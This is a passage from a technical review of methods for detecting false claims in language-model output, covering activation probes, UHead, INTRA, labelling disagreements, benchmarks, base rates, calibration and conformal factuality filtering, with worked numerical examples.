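The training data contained no medical prompts from that test set and no mathematics problems, so the probes learned something that carries over to new material. But on long responses, the comparison favours the probes in one respect, because they were trained on labels from the same procedure that produced the test labels, and the baselines were not. A probe can therefore learn the procedure's biases, such as counting an obscure name as false when a search finds nothing.

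A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 also makes many mistakes. The LoRA probe caught 72% of the false entities in the long factual responses at a threshold that flagged 10% of the true ones. If a response contained 100 entities, 20 of them false, the probe would catch about 14 of the false ones and wrongly flag 8 true ones.

LoRA also changes the model, which may change its answers. A penalty on differences between the new and original token probabilities limited this. On Llama 3.1 8B, a moderate penalty kept the AUROC at 0.89, and a judge model chose the altered model's answers slightly more often than the original's. A linear probe avoids the problem because it leaves the model unchanged.

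In a further experiment, the system stopped an answer and replaced it with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Without this monitoring, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of difficult short questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Monitoring made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection of false tokens.

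### Using attention instead of hidden states

When a model writes a token, its attention weights record how much each part of a layer, called a head, draws on each earlier token. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) presents UHead, a detector that uses these weights and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. It needs the weights for only the few tokens before the current one.

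UHead is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 10 million parameters. It takes the features for the whole response, along with a marker for the tokens in the claim. It averages its results over those tokens and estimates the probability that the claim is false. Because it processes the surrounding text, it can in principle use a clue that appears before the claim.

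UHead's training data came from a model's answers to prompts such as requests for biographies. GPT-4o split the answers into claims, then reasoned about each claim and labelled it supported, unsupported or unknown. Labelling the answers to 3,300 prompts cost about $100. GPT-4o did this without searching for evidence, so UHead learned partly to predict GPT-4o's judgments. GPT-4o also produced the test labels.

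The table shows AUPRC for claims by Mistral 7B after training on biographies alone. The score for guessing varies with the share of false claims. CCP is the method based on competing token probabilities.

| Method | Biographies | Films | Landmarks | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| CCP | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| UHead | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

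UHead was best on seven of the eight subjects tested. It also worked in other languages. A version for Gemma 2 9B, trained only on English biographies, scored 0.54 on Chinese ones, compared with 0.23 for guessing and 0.44 for the best method that needs no training. UHead added about 5% to the running time, not counting claim extraction.

The choice of features explains part of the result. On a separate set of biographies, the same network scored 0.64 with attention weights and probabilities but only 0.58 with hidden states. The hidden-state version began to overfit, or memorise its training examples, after one to three passes through the data. Shelmanov and colleagues suggest that hidden states contain a lot of information about a text's topic, which a detector can learn by mistake. *Gaokerena* (2026) has since applied the method to a Persian medical model.

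### Checking a claim from any source

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) introduces INTRA, a probe that scores a single claim without needing the original response. A person or any model may have written the claim, and INTRA passes it through an open model to obtain activations. Unlike the entity probes and UHead, INTRA gives higher scores to claims that are more likely to be true. It works in three steps.

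1. **Combine the tokens.** At each layer l, INTRA calculates a weighted average of the hidden states of the claim's tokens, h_l = Σ α_i h_l(i). The weight α_i is e^(θ · h_l(i)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the tokens. Training chooses θ, so the probe can learn to give more weight to informative words, such as "Physics" and "1911", than to "the".
2. **Score each middle layer.** A linear classifier turns the average into a probability that the claim is true, p_l = σ(W · h_l). For Llama 3.1 8B, INTRA does this for layers 11 to 22.
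3. **Combine the layers.** INTRA first adjusts the probabilities so that they have a similar distribution at every layer, since 0.8 may be a high score at one layer and an ordinary one at another. A regression then gives each layer a weight β_l and adds up the results: score = Σ β_l q(p_l) + b, where q is the adjustment.

One part of the training data determines θ and W, and another part determines the layer weights. On Llama, combining layers 11 to 22 gave an average AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.744 for layer 16 alone.

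Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini. The datasets include claims about obscure subjects, real-world claims checked by people, claims in 25 languages and claims taken from long responses. The researchers trained the probes on only one of the nine, PopQA, which contains claims made from short questions and answers. The one exception was UHead, which they used in its published form. The paper's results for each dataset also make it possible to calculate averages without PopQA:

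| Method | Average AUROC, all nine | Average AUROC without PopQA | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 0.733 | 0.717 | 56 ms |
| Stated confidence | 0.720 | 0.726 | 250 ms |
| Stated confidence with web search | 0.775 | 0.777 | 950 ms |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 0.840 | 0.839 | not reported |

INTRA had the highest average of the methods that used only the small models, but its lead over stated confidence came entirely from PopQA. Stated confidence worked slightly better on the eight datasets that were new to INTRA. INTRA's clearest advantage is speed, since it took about 6% as long as the search-based method. It also always returns a score, whereas the models gave a refusal or similar response to up to 58% of the non-English claims when asked to judge them.

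GPT-4.1 without search did better on average than the small models did with search, which suggests that a larger model's knowledge can matter more than the choice of detector.

### Do probes work outside their training data?

Results differ widely between datasets, which averages do not show. The table shows AUROC for four detectors using Llama 3.1 8B. The mass-mean probe takes its weights from the difference between the average activations of true and false claims. WildHallucinations contains claims from long responses about obscure subjects, and AVeriTeC contains real-world claims.

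| Detector | PopQA | Cities | WildHallucinations | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probe | 0.795 | 0.999 | 0.563 | 0.630 |
| UHead | 0.657 | 0.616 | 0.742 | 0.521 |
| INTRA | 0.893 | 0.990 | 0.735 | 0.667 |
| Stated confidence with web search | 0.728 | 0.984 | 0.710 | 0.744 |

The mass-mean probe is almost perfect on statements from the paper that introduced it, such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland", but close to guessing on long responses. UHead shows the reverse pattern. The test puts UHead at a disadvantage, because UHead was designed to use the attention weights from the original response and here it had only an isolated claim. INTRA was more consistent on Llama, but on Phi-4-mini the mass-mean probe and another older method both averaged nearly four points higher than INTRA.

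These results don't necessarily conflict with UHead's success on films and events, because that experiment changed the subject but kept the same model, prompt style and source of labels. Response length can also matter. In tests of the entity probes on Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long responses than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long responses lost less than 0.05 on short answers compared with probes trained on short ones. Short answers take much less work to label, but they are a poor substitute for training on the long responses that most need claim-level scores.

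### Truth, familiarity or the dataset?

A probe can separate true claims from false ones without detecting truth. If most of the false claims in its training data are about obscure people, for example, it can do well by detecting obscurity.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's activations mainly show whether it is recalling something it has learned. A model that has learned almost nothing about Brenda Johnston may still name a city when asked where she was born, which the researchers call an unassociated error. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago makes an associated error, because it has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago. The same link produces the correct answer when the model is asked where he studied.

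To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the predictions changed more than they did on average for correct answers. The researchers then trained separate probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. With Llama 3 8B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones. Token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones, which is no better than guessing.

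Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. In the most popular third of subjects, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Associated errors, which are the hard cases, therefore made up nearly 30% of the errors in that group, compared with about 1% in the least popular third. The claim that Curie won the physics prize in 1911 looks like a typical associated error, because she is strongly linked to both the prize and the year. However, the study tested only short sentence completions, not claims in long responses.

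Other studies measure how much hidden states add to simpler information. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), one task depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for a Qwen model, and adding hidden states to a detector that already used the model's outputs improved it by only 0.002. The gains were larger on multiple-choice questions, at 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most three percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. The paper argues that a model has to represent its decision to refuse a question but does not have to represent whether its answer is true.

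*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that hidden states early in a model's reasoning added little across questions once each question's difficulty was known, but could still help distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, where difficulty is equal. The difference matters for highlighting because a probe that detects only hard subjects might flag everything in a biography of an obscure person without showing which claims are false. An AUROC calculated over claims from many responses does not separate the ability to detect hard subjects from the ability to detect false claims. Comparing true and false claims within the same response would be a better test.

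Negated statements also help test whether a probe detects truth or only whether two names usually appear together. A probe that detects only the latter would give "Zürich is not in Switzerland" a high score. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), early-layer probes trained on statements without negation had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. The same kind of probe handled negation well in the middle layers. The failures that Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 may therefore depend partly on the choice of layer.

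Researchers also disagree about whether there is one signal for truth or several. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, calculated the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect answers on three question sets. In two of the three small models they compared, these differences were almost unrelated across question sets. A probe based on science questions worked on other factual questions but failed on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions.

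Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a general signal may exist even if a probe fails on new material, because the probe's training data may not have been varied enough to isolate it. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and probes trained on any one type worked well on the others. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on all the types together worked well on every one.

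This supports a mixture of general and specific signals, but it doesn't show that the model uses the general one. Changing the activations along the general direction slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while changing them along the specific directions strengthened it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) raises the possibility that some probes detect a confident style that happens to go with correct answers.

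Ying and colleagues' reply also does not answer Cheang and colleagues' main objection. A model may represent clear truths and falsehoods differently but still represent a false association it learned in training as true. No probe on that model is likely to detect such an error reliably, however varied the probe's training data.

### Larger and closed models

Probes seem to keep working as models grow, at least up to 70 billion parameters, the largest size in these studies. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) tested 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. On three benchmarks, probes reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.96 to 0.98 for the 70-billion-parameter models. However, these benchmarks use prewritten answers, so a probe may partly be learning how the benchmarks' creators wrote the false ones.

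Only the company that runs a closed model can access its activations and train such a probe on them. The company could offer the probe's scores as part of its service.

People without access to a closed model's internals can instead pass its text through an open model and probe the open model's activations. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) do this in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* with 18 features, including how strongly the open model attends to a source document. They trained the detector on 72,135 examples and tried seven open models. The best and worst differed by only 2.3 points of AUROC, although the largest model was 18 times the size of the smallest. The method can therefore use a small model and little compute, but the narrow gap also suggests that the detector relies less on the open model's factual knowledge than on other features of the text.

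The entity probes also work on text from other models, with an AUROC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on text from the model they were trained on. But every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a large model can state correct facts that the smaller model processing the text never learned, so the probe is less able to identify them as true. That would be especially a problem when a small open model checks the output of a much larger closed one.

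## How accurate are the detectors, and who decides what is true?

A detector's accuracy is its agreement with a set of labels, and the labels depend on who assigned them and what evidence they had. Two studies of biographies written by GPT-4o mini got very different results. Bouchard and colleagues compared the claims with the Wikipedia article on each person and counted 65% as true. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, compared them with passages retrieved from Wikipedia and found that an average of 13% were supported. The studies used different lists of people, but that probably doesn't explain the fivefold gap by itself. In the second study, the passages neither supported nor contradicted the largest group of claims. A detector that gave those claims high scores would often be right according to the first study's labels and wrong according to the second's.

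### Labels from crowd workers and experts

SAFE, a system that checks claims with Google searches, agreed with crowd workers' labels on 72% of about 16,000 claims. Its developers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76, with the crowd workers in 19, and with neither in the other 5. If those 100 are typical, the crowd workers' labels were wrong for about 23% of all the claims (81% of the 28% in dispute).

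That may be too harsh on the crowd workers. They judged the claims against Wikipedia, whereas SAFE and its developers could use the whole web, so some of the labels counted as wrong may be correct if Wikipedia is the only source. SAFE's developers also settled the disputes between their own system and the workers. In a later test by Wang and colleagues, SAFE did little better than guessing.

Experts also disagree about whether claims are supported. *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on 4,592 claims from Scopus AI, an assistant that answers research questions using the abstracts of papers. An expert in the field labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. If a language model chose the same label, the label stood. Otherwise a second expert labelled the claim,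 and a third, who could read the first two experts' reasons, chose the final label. About half the claims needed a second expert, and on these the first two experts agreed only 55% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.30).

The winning team, Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025), found inconsistent labels on very similar claims, as they report in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*. When a claim contained information missing from the abstracts, the experts sometimes chose "contradicted" and sometimes "unverifiable", even when their written reasons were almost identical.

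Inconsistent labels can affect which detector scores highest. Schopf and colleagues' best system, a combination of small models trained on the competition's data, had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.43 for GPT-4o with written instructions. They suggest that the trained models could learn the experts' habits, while GPT-4o followed the written definitions. Telling another large model, DeepSeek-R1, to split each claim into parts lowered its score from 0.49 to 0.44. It tended to reject a claim over one unsupported detail, whereas the experts seemed to judge the overall meaning. The test also contained only claims on which an expert and a language model had disagreed, which probably put other language models at a disadvantage.

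### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid some of this work by inserting the errors themselves. Li and colleagues had a language model plant errors in 65% of the Scopus AI claims before the experts saw them. In the final labels, 38.7% of the claims were supported, more than the 35% that the model had left alone. The experts therefore judged some of the altered claims to be supported, so planted errors need checking as well.

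Planted errors may also differ from the errors that models make naturally. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which systems had to find errors in answers about images. Some answers were a random sample of model outputs, and others contained mistakes that people had added on purpose. The ranking of the systems was similar on both kinds, with a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91 depending on the language. But in English and Chinese, the scores themselves depended on how the organisers had chosen the answers. Planted errors therefore seem good enough for comparing detectors, but not for estimating how accurate one will be in ordinary use.

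### When a model grades its own claims

Many recent studies use a language model to assign the labels, because human labeling is slow and expensive. In the study by Bouchard and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash split the responses into claims, merged duplicates, wrote the questions for question-based scoring and graded every claim. It was also one of the five models tested. This is circular, because a model that has learned something false could write a false claim and then grade it as true. Gemini was given the relevant Wikipedia article for grading, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

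To test whether Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured its own claims when grading, the researchers had GPT-4o regrade 400 claims from each of four models, half of which Gemini had graded true and half false. The two graders agreed on 89% to 92% of the claims, and on 82% to 85% of a similar sample of sentences. Agreement was 91.8% for Gemini's own claims and 92.0% for GPT-4o's, so there is no sign that Gemini favoured itself. This is useful evidence about bias, but two models can share a mistake, and no humans graded the claims for comparison. The researchers did check the claim extraction by hand and found that 409 of 410 claims matched the response, though 13 needed more context to make sense.

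### Tests that require finding the error

A detector can rank claims well and still misidentify which words are wrong. Mu-SHROOM, the 2025 competition in 14 languages, tested whether systems could identify those words. Its organisers, Vazquez and colleagues, wrote factual questions based on Wikipedia pages, collected answers from 38 models and chose those that seemed to contain errors. At least three annotators per answer then marked the fewest characters that needed changing or deleting to correct it.

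A character counts as an error if more than half the annotators marked it. The main score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of characters in both the system's marking and the reference, divided by the number in either.

Suppose a response says that Curie won the Nobel Prize "in Physics in 1911". One annotator marks "1911", another "in 1911" and a third "Physics in 1911". Two of the three marked all of "in 1911", so that is the reference. A system that marks the same seven characters scores 1, and one that marks only the four characters of "1911" scores 4/7, or 0.57.

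The best English system had an IoU of 0.65, while agreement between the English annotators was 0.49. The two figures use different formulas, so they don't show that the system did better than people. Agreement is the share of annotators who marked a character, averaged over every character that anyone marked. In the Curie example it is (4 + 7 + 15)/(3 × 15), or 0.58. If the three annotators were scored as the systems were, they would get 0.57, 1 and 0.47, an average of 0.68. The agreement formula also gives lower values when there are more annotators, as there were for English, Spanish and Chinese. Agreement is therefore only a rough guide to the best score a system could achieve.

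Mu-SHROOM also measured the correlation between a system's probability for each character and the share of annotators who marked it. This correlation and IoU can give very different results. The system with the highest IoU in Spanish, 0.53, had a correlation of 0.01, so its probabilities would be useless for showing degrees of doubt. Measuring the correlation treats disagreement between annotators as information that a good system should reproduce, whereas Schmidt and colleagues, who studied how annotators differ in splitting text into facts, see disagreement as a sign that the guidelines are too vague.

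The table compares Mu-SHROOM with three other tests. SciHal, the competition on Scopus AI claims, supplies each claim separately, so systems only have to identify the type of error. *SHAM-Bench* combines six existing collections of labelled responses.

| Test | What a system has to do | Scoring rule | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM (2025) | Mark errors in short answers | IoU with the majority's marking | 0.65 in English, 0.53 to 0.78 across languages |
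| SciHal (2025) | Give each claim one of three labels, or one of eight | F1, weighted by how common each label is | 0.62 with three labels, 0.47 with eight |
| SHROOM-Visions (2026) | Mark errors in answers about images | IoU with everything that any annotator marked | 0.51, averaged over four languages |
| *SHAM-Bench* (2026) | Mark errors in six kinds of text | F1 over tokens | 0.52 |

Human performance on SciHal can be estimated by scoring one expert's labels against the other's, using the same metric as for the systems. On the disputed claims, this gives a weighted F1 of about 0.54 with three labels and 0.43 with eight. The best systems scored slightly higher, but they were scored against the final labels, which the third expert had settled. Because the experts disagreed this much, a system that scored much higher might only have learned the labellers' habits.

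SHROOM-Visions is the successor to Mu-SHROOM, but their results are not directly comparable because SHROOM-Visions uses images and counts a character as an error if even one annotator marked it. In the Curie example, the reference would be all 15 characters of "Physics in 1911", and a system that marked "in 1911" would score 0.47 instead of 1. The test also could not clearly separate the leading systems. When Vázquez and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test answers, the top English system's rank on one measure varied from 1st to 10th.

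*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes another competition. In its first task, systems judge whether each answer contains a hallucination. In the second, they also choose the correct answer from six options. Neither task requires them to locate errors. The first task tests detectors separately on new questions and on models that were not in the training data, which matters because developers often replace models.

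Retrieving evidence seems to help detectors find errors. About half of the Mu-SHROOM submissions used retrieved documents, and a submission that used them had about a 70% chance of scoring a higher IoU than one that did not. Even so, Vazquez and colleagues report that the top teams missed at least 20% of the marked errors.

### Why scores from different datasets cannot be ranked together

A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on one dataset may be worse than a detector with 0.75 on another. AUROC measures how well a detector separates the true and false claims in a particular dataset, so it depends on how different the true claims are from the false ones.

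Suppose a dataset has 100 claims about famous people, 10 of them false, and 100 about obscure people, 50 of them false. A detector gives every claim about a famous person a score of 0.9 and every other claim a score of 0.4. It cannot distinguish a true claim from a false one about the same person, but its AUROC is 0.74 (counting ties as half). On a dataset with only famous people, its AUROC would be 0.5.

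Results also vary with the questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best AUROC in the study by Bouchard and colleagues was 0.80 on biographies and 0.67 on science and geography, although the share of false claims was almost the same (28% and 29%). Studies are even harder to compare because researchers extract claims, remove opinions and assign labels differently. Researchers can rank detectors fairly only if all of them score the same claims, with the same labels.

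Another problem with F1 is that it depends on how common errors are. In *SHAM-Bench*, 46.6% of the words in one set of summaries are errors, compared with 3% in another. A detector that marked every word as an error would have an F1, calculated over all the words together, of about 0.64 on the first set and 0.06 on the second.

The benchmark's overall scores also don't show how much results vary between tasks. The top system, a Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.87 on questions from RAGTruth but 0.35 on biographies. GPT-5 mini, with no special training, scored slightly lower overall (0.50) but was the most consistent, ranging from 0.40 to 0.60 across the six tasks. It is probably the safer choice for checking many kinds of text.

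### How often is a flag right?

Even with perfect labels, a reader cannot tell from a detector's accuracy alone how far to trust its flags. That also depends on the base rate, which is the share of claims that are false. If b is the base rate, r the share of false claims that the detector catches and f the share of true claims that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

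The table applies this to 1,000 claims, using a detector that catches 80% of false claims and flags 10% of true ones.

| False claims | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 (28%) | 224 | 72 | 76% |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The first row uses the error rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies. If only 5% of a better model's claims were false, about 70% of the claims the same detector flagged would be true. The flags would still be somewhat useful, since a flagged claim would be about six times as likely to be false as an average one.

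Most detectors are also less accurate than the one in this example. A detector with these rates would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.85, higher than any consistency score achieved in the study by Bouchard and colleagues. At the same false-alarm rate, the best entity probe for Llama 3.3 70B caught fewer than 80% of the false entities in long responses.

The newest models in these studies date from 2025, so none of the studies tested a detector on claims by the leading models of late 2026. Nearly two fifths of the examples in *SHAM-Bench* come from summarisation and translation systems built in 2020 or earlier. Vectara's leaderboard covers recent models, but it reports the share of summaries, not claims, that contain an error. That share was 6.5% to 19.2% for the models mentioned earlier. If each summary had ten claims and each faulty summary had one error, between 0.7% and 1.9% of the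 claims would be unsupported. At those rates, only about 5% to 13% of the example detector's flags would be right. Error rates on open questions about obscure subjects could be much higher.

Benchmarks usually contain more errors than ordinary responses do. The Mu-SHROOM organisers looked for answers with mistakes, and the SciHal organisers added mistakes. A detector's flags will therefore tend to be right less often in use than in these tests, even if the detector catches the same share of errors and has the same rate of false alarms.

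Detectors are also harder to evaluate when false claims are rare. When GPT-4o regraded claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already graded, it rejected about 9.5% of those Gemini had graded true and accepted about 7% of those graded false. If 28% of claims were false by Gemini's labels, a detector that matched GPT-4o's verdicts exactly would be right on 79% of the claims it flagged. If only 5% were false and the graders disagreed at the same rates, it would be right on 34%. A low figure could therefore result from a poor detector or from a few mistakes in the labels.

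### Missing facts and important mistakes

A detector that scores only the claims in a response can't detect omissions. A biography of Marie Curie that mentions her Nobel Prize in physics but not the one in chemistry could still get a perfect score for every claim.

Jafari and colleagues measure such omissions by comparing the response with a list of facts from retrieved documents. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The method rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1, then adds them to get the fact's importance. Importance-weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the response covers, divided by the total importance of all the listed facts.

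Suppose the list for Curie contains four facts:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 5 | 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| She shared the physics prize | 4 | 4 | 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 |
| She was born in Warsaw | 4 | 3 | 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 |
| Her father was a teacher | 2 | 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

A response that covers only the two facts about prizes has a weighted recall of 3.5/5, or 0.70. One that covers only her birthplace and her father's job has 1.5/5, or 0.30. Without the weights, both would score 0.50.

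The researchers tested six models on biographies, on questions about 38 topics (LongFact) and on prompts based on web documents (LongForm). On LongForm, no model covered more than 9% of the facts on average, while 20% to 33% of the models' claims had support. The paper concludes that models are much better at precision (the share of claims with support) than at recall (the share of facts covered), but three of the six models had higher recall than precision on LongFact. For example, GPT-4o mini covered 43% of the facts, and 39% of its claims had support.

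Models that wrote more did not reliably cover more facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the LongFact list and covered 44% of the facts, but only 29% of its claims had support. GPT-4o mini covered almost as much with about five claims per fact. These figures depend on what the search found, and a language model made all the judgments, including which facts were important.

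Counting every claim equally also hides serious mistakes. Suppose someone asks when Curie won the physics prize, and the response gives the wrong year along with 24 true claims about her life. Its factual precision is 96%, the same as if it had given the right year and made one mistake about her schooling. In *All claims are equal, but some claims are more equal than others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem with VITALERRORS, a set of 6,733 questions with model responses that they minimally edited to remove or falsify key information. Scores on existing factuality measures changed too little in response to these edits. Wanner and colleagues propose measures that give more weight to claims that are relevant and important to the question, and report that these detect such errors more reliably.

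### Differences between subjects, languages and rare topics

The subject affects both the kind of error and how easy it is to detect. Jafari and colleagues found that claims contradicting the evidence were most common in biographies, perhaps because biographies contain many exact details, such as years of birth. A verifier can find specific evidence against such claims. In the other two sets, a larger share of the unsupported claims had no evidence for or against them.

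Results also differ between languages, but the labels explain part of the difference. The table shows six of the 14 languages in Mu-SHROOM.

| Language | Annotator agreement | Best IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Hindi | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| English | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Czech | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.53 |

In every language, systems tended to score higher on answers where the annotators agreed more, but the correlation was only 0.16 to 0.37. The questions also differed between languages, and about three quarters of the Hindi ones had no equivalent in other languages. In SHROOM-Visions, the best IoU was higher in Chinese (0.53) than in English (0.48), the reverse of the order in Mu-SHROOM. Neither competition therefore shows that detection is inherently easier in one language.

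There is less evidence on rare subjects. Min and colleagues found in 2023 that models made more errors about less well-known people, and a detector's flags are more likely to be right when errors are more common. But obscure subjects also have less documentation, which makes claims about them harder to label correctly.

Errors about famous subjects are less common, so a larger share of the flags are false alarms. A larger share of the errors also come from strong but mistaken associations, which probes have trouble detecting.

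## What does a score promise, and can it be turned into a guarantee?

A detector that ranks claims well can still be badly calibrated, so a score of 0.8 does not always mean that a claim has an 80% chance of being true.

### Good rankings, poor probabilities

Two common measures of calibration are expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. To calculate ECE, researchers group claims with similar scores, find the gap between each group's average score and its share of true claims, and average the gaps:

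ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |share true in group b − average score in group b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in group b and N is the total. The Brier score needs no groups. It averages the squared difference between each claim's score p and its label z, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − z_i)²

Lower values are better for both. Suppose a detector divides 100 claims into two groups of 50. In the higher-scoring group, 45 claims are true, and in the lower-scoring group, 30 are true. The table shows three ways to score the groups.

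| Scores for the two groups | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.165 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.425 |
| 0.75 for every claim | 0.50 | 0 | 0.188 |

The first two rows rank the claims identically, but in the second row, 90% of claims scored 0.3 are true. In the third row, every claim's score is the overall share of true claims. The ECE is perfect and the Brier score is nearly as good as in the first row, but the scores cannot help find errors. For this reason, *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives AUROC more weight than the other two measures.

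Bouchard and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and question set, and most claim-level scores rarely had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1. PageRank and two other graph-based scores consistently had an ECE above 0.6. Much of PageRank's error arises because its scores sum to 1 across all the claims and answers in the graph. With about 75 different claims and ten answers, the average score is roughly 0.01, even though about 70% of the claims are true.

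### Why recalibration may not last

A developer can fix a bad scale by recalibrating the scores, which means collecting labelled claims and replacing each score with the share of claims at that score that are true. In the example above, 0.3 would become 0.9 and 0.2 would become 0.6. The ranking would stay the same, so the detector would be no better at separating true claims from false ones.

The new scores may also be wrong for a different subject or group of users. Suppose that half of the labelled claims with a raw score of 0.5 are about famous people, and 90% of these are true. The other half are about obscure people, and only 50% are true. Recalibration changes the score to 0.7, the average for the two groups, which is too low for famous people and too high for obscure ones. A historian who asks only about obscure people would find that half of the claims marked 0.7 are false.

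Training a model to adjust its probabilities does not always improve calibration, even on average. LitCab adds a small trained layer that adjusts a model's token probabilities. When Liu and Wang applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.162 to 0.212 on FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to produce errors, and hardly changed on two other sets.

### Choosing a threshold with conformal factuality

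Even a well-calibrated score does not tell a developer how often a whole response will be free of errors. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, address this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to control how often a system makes mistakes. Their method removes low-scoring claims and chooses the threshold as follows:

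1. Collect n prompts like those the system will receive. Generate a response to each one, split it into claims and score them.
2. Label every claim true or false.
3. For each response, find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim.
4. Sort these n thresholds from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the allowed error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
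5. In each new response, remove the claims that score below this threshold. A language model then joins the remaining claims into readable text.

The four Curie claims scored 0.95 (Warsaw), 0.80 (1867), 0.60 (the false claim about the prize) and 0.55 (Paris). The lowest threshold that removes the false claim is just above 0.60, which also removes the true claim about Paris. A response with no false claims needs no filtering, so its threshold is 0.

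With 99 labelled responses and an allowed error rate of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the system uses the 90th smallest threshold. Suppose we also label one new response and find the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims. If the new prompt comes from the same population as the others, this threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the sorted list. In 90 of those places, it is no higher than the threshold the system uses, so the filter removes every false claim. The probability of an error-free result is therefore at least 90% and, if there are no ties, at most 91%.

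The guarantee holds even if the scores are random, but the filter would then have to remove almost every claim. The number of labelled responses limits how strict the target can be. With 99 responses, α cannot be less than 1% unless the filter removes every claim.

Small samples can make a strict threshold depend on very few responses. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests targets of 90% and 95% on 60 questions. If half of these are used to choose the threshold, the 95% target requires the largest of 30 values, one per response. The response with the highest-scoring error then determines how much the system removes from all the others.

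Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 and hand-labelled its responses to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by counting how many of five further answers supported it. About a quarter of the original biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free responses by about 15 percentage points.

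### What the guarantee covers

If the labelled prompts and the new prompt are random draws from the same population, the filtered response has a probability of at least 1 − α of containing no claim that the labelling procedure would mark as false. This guarantee holds on average over prompts, not for each particular claim, response or topic. For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 prompts are about famous people, and 95% of their filtered responses are free of errors. The other 100 are about obscure people, and only 45% of their filtered responses are free of errors. The overall rate is 90%, which satisfies the guarantee for α = 0.1.

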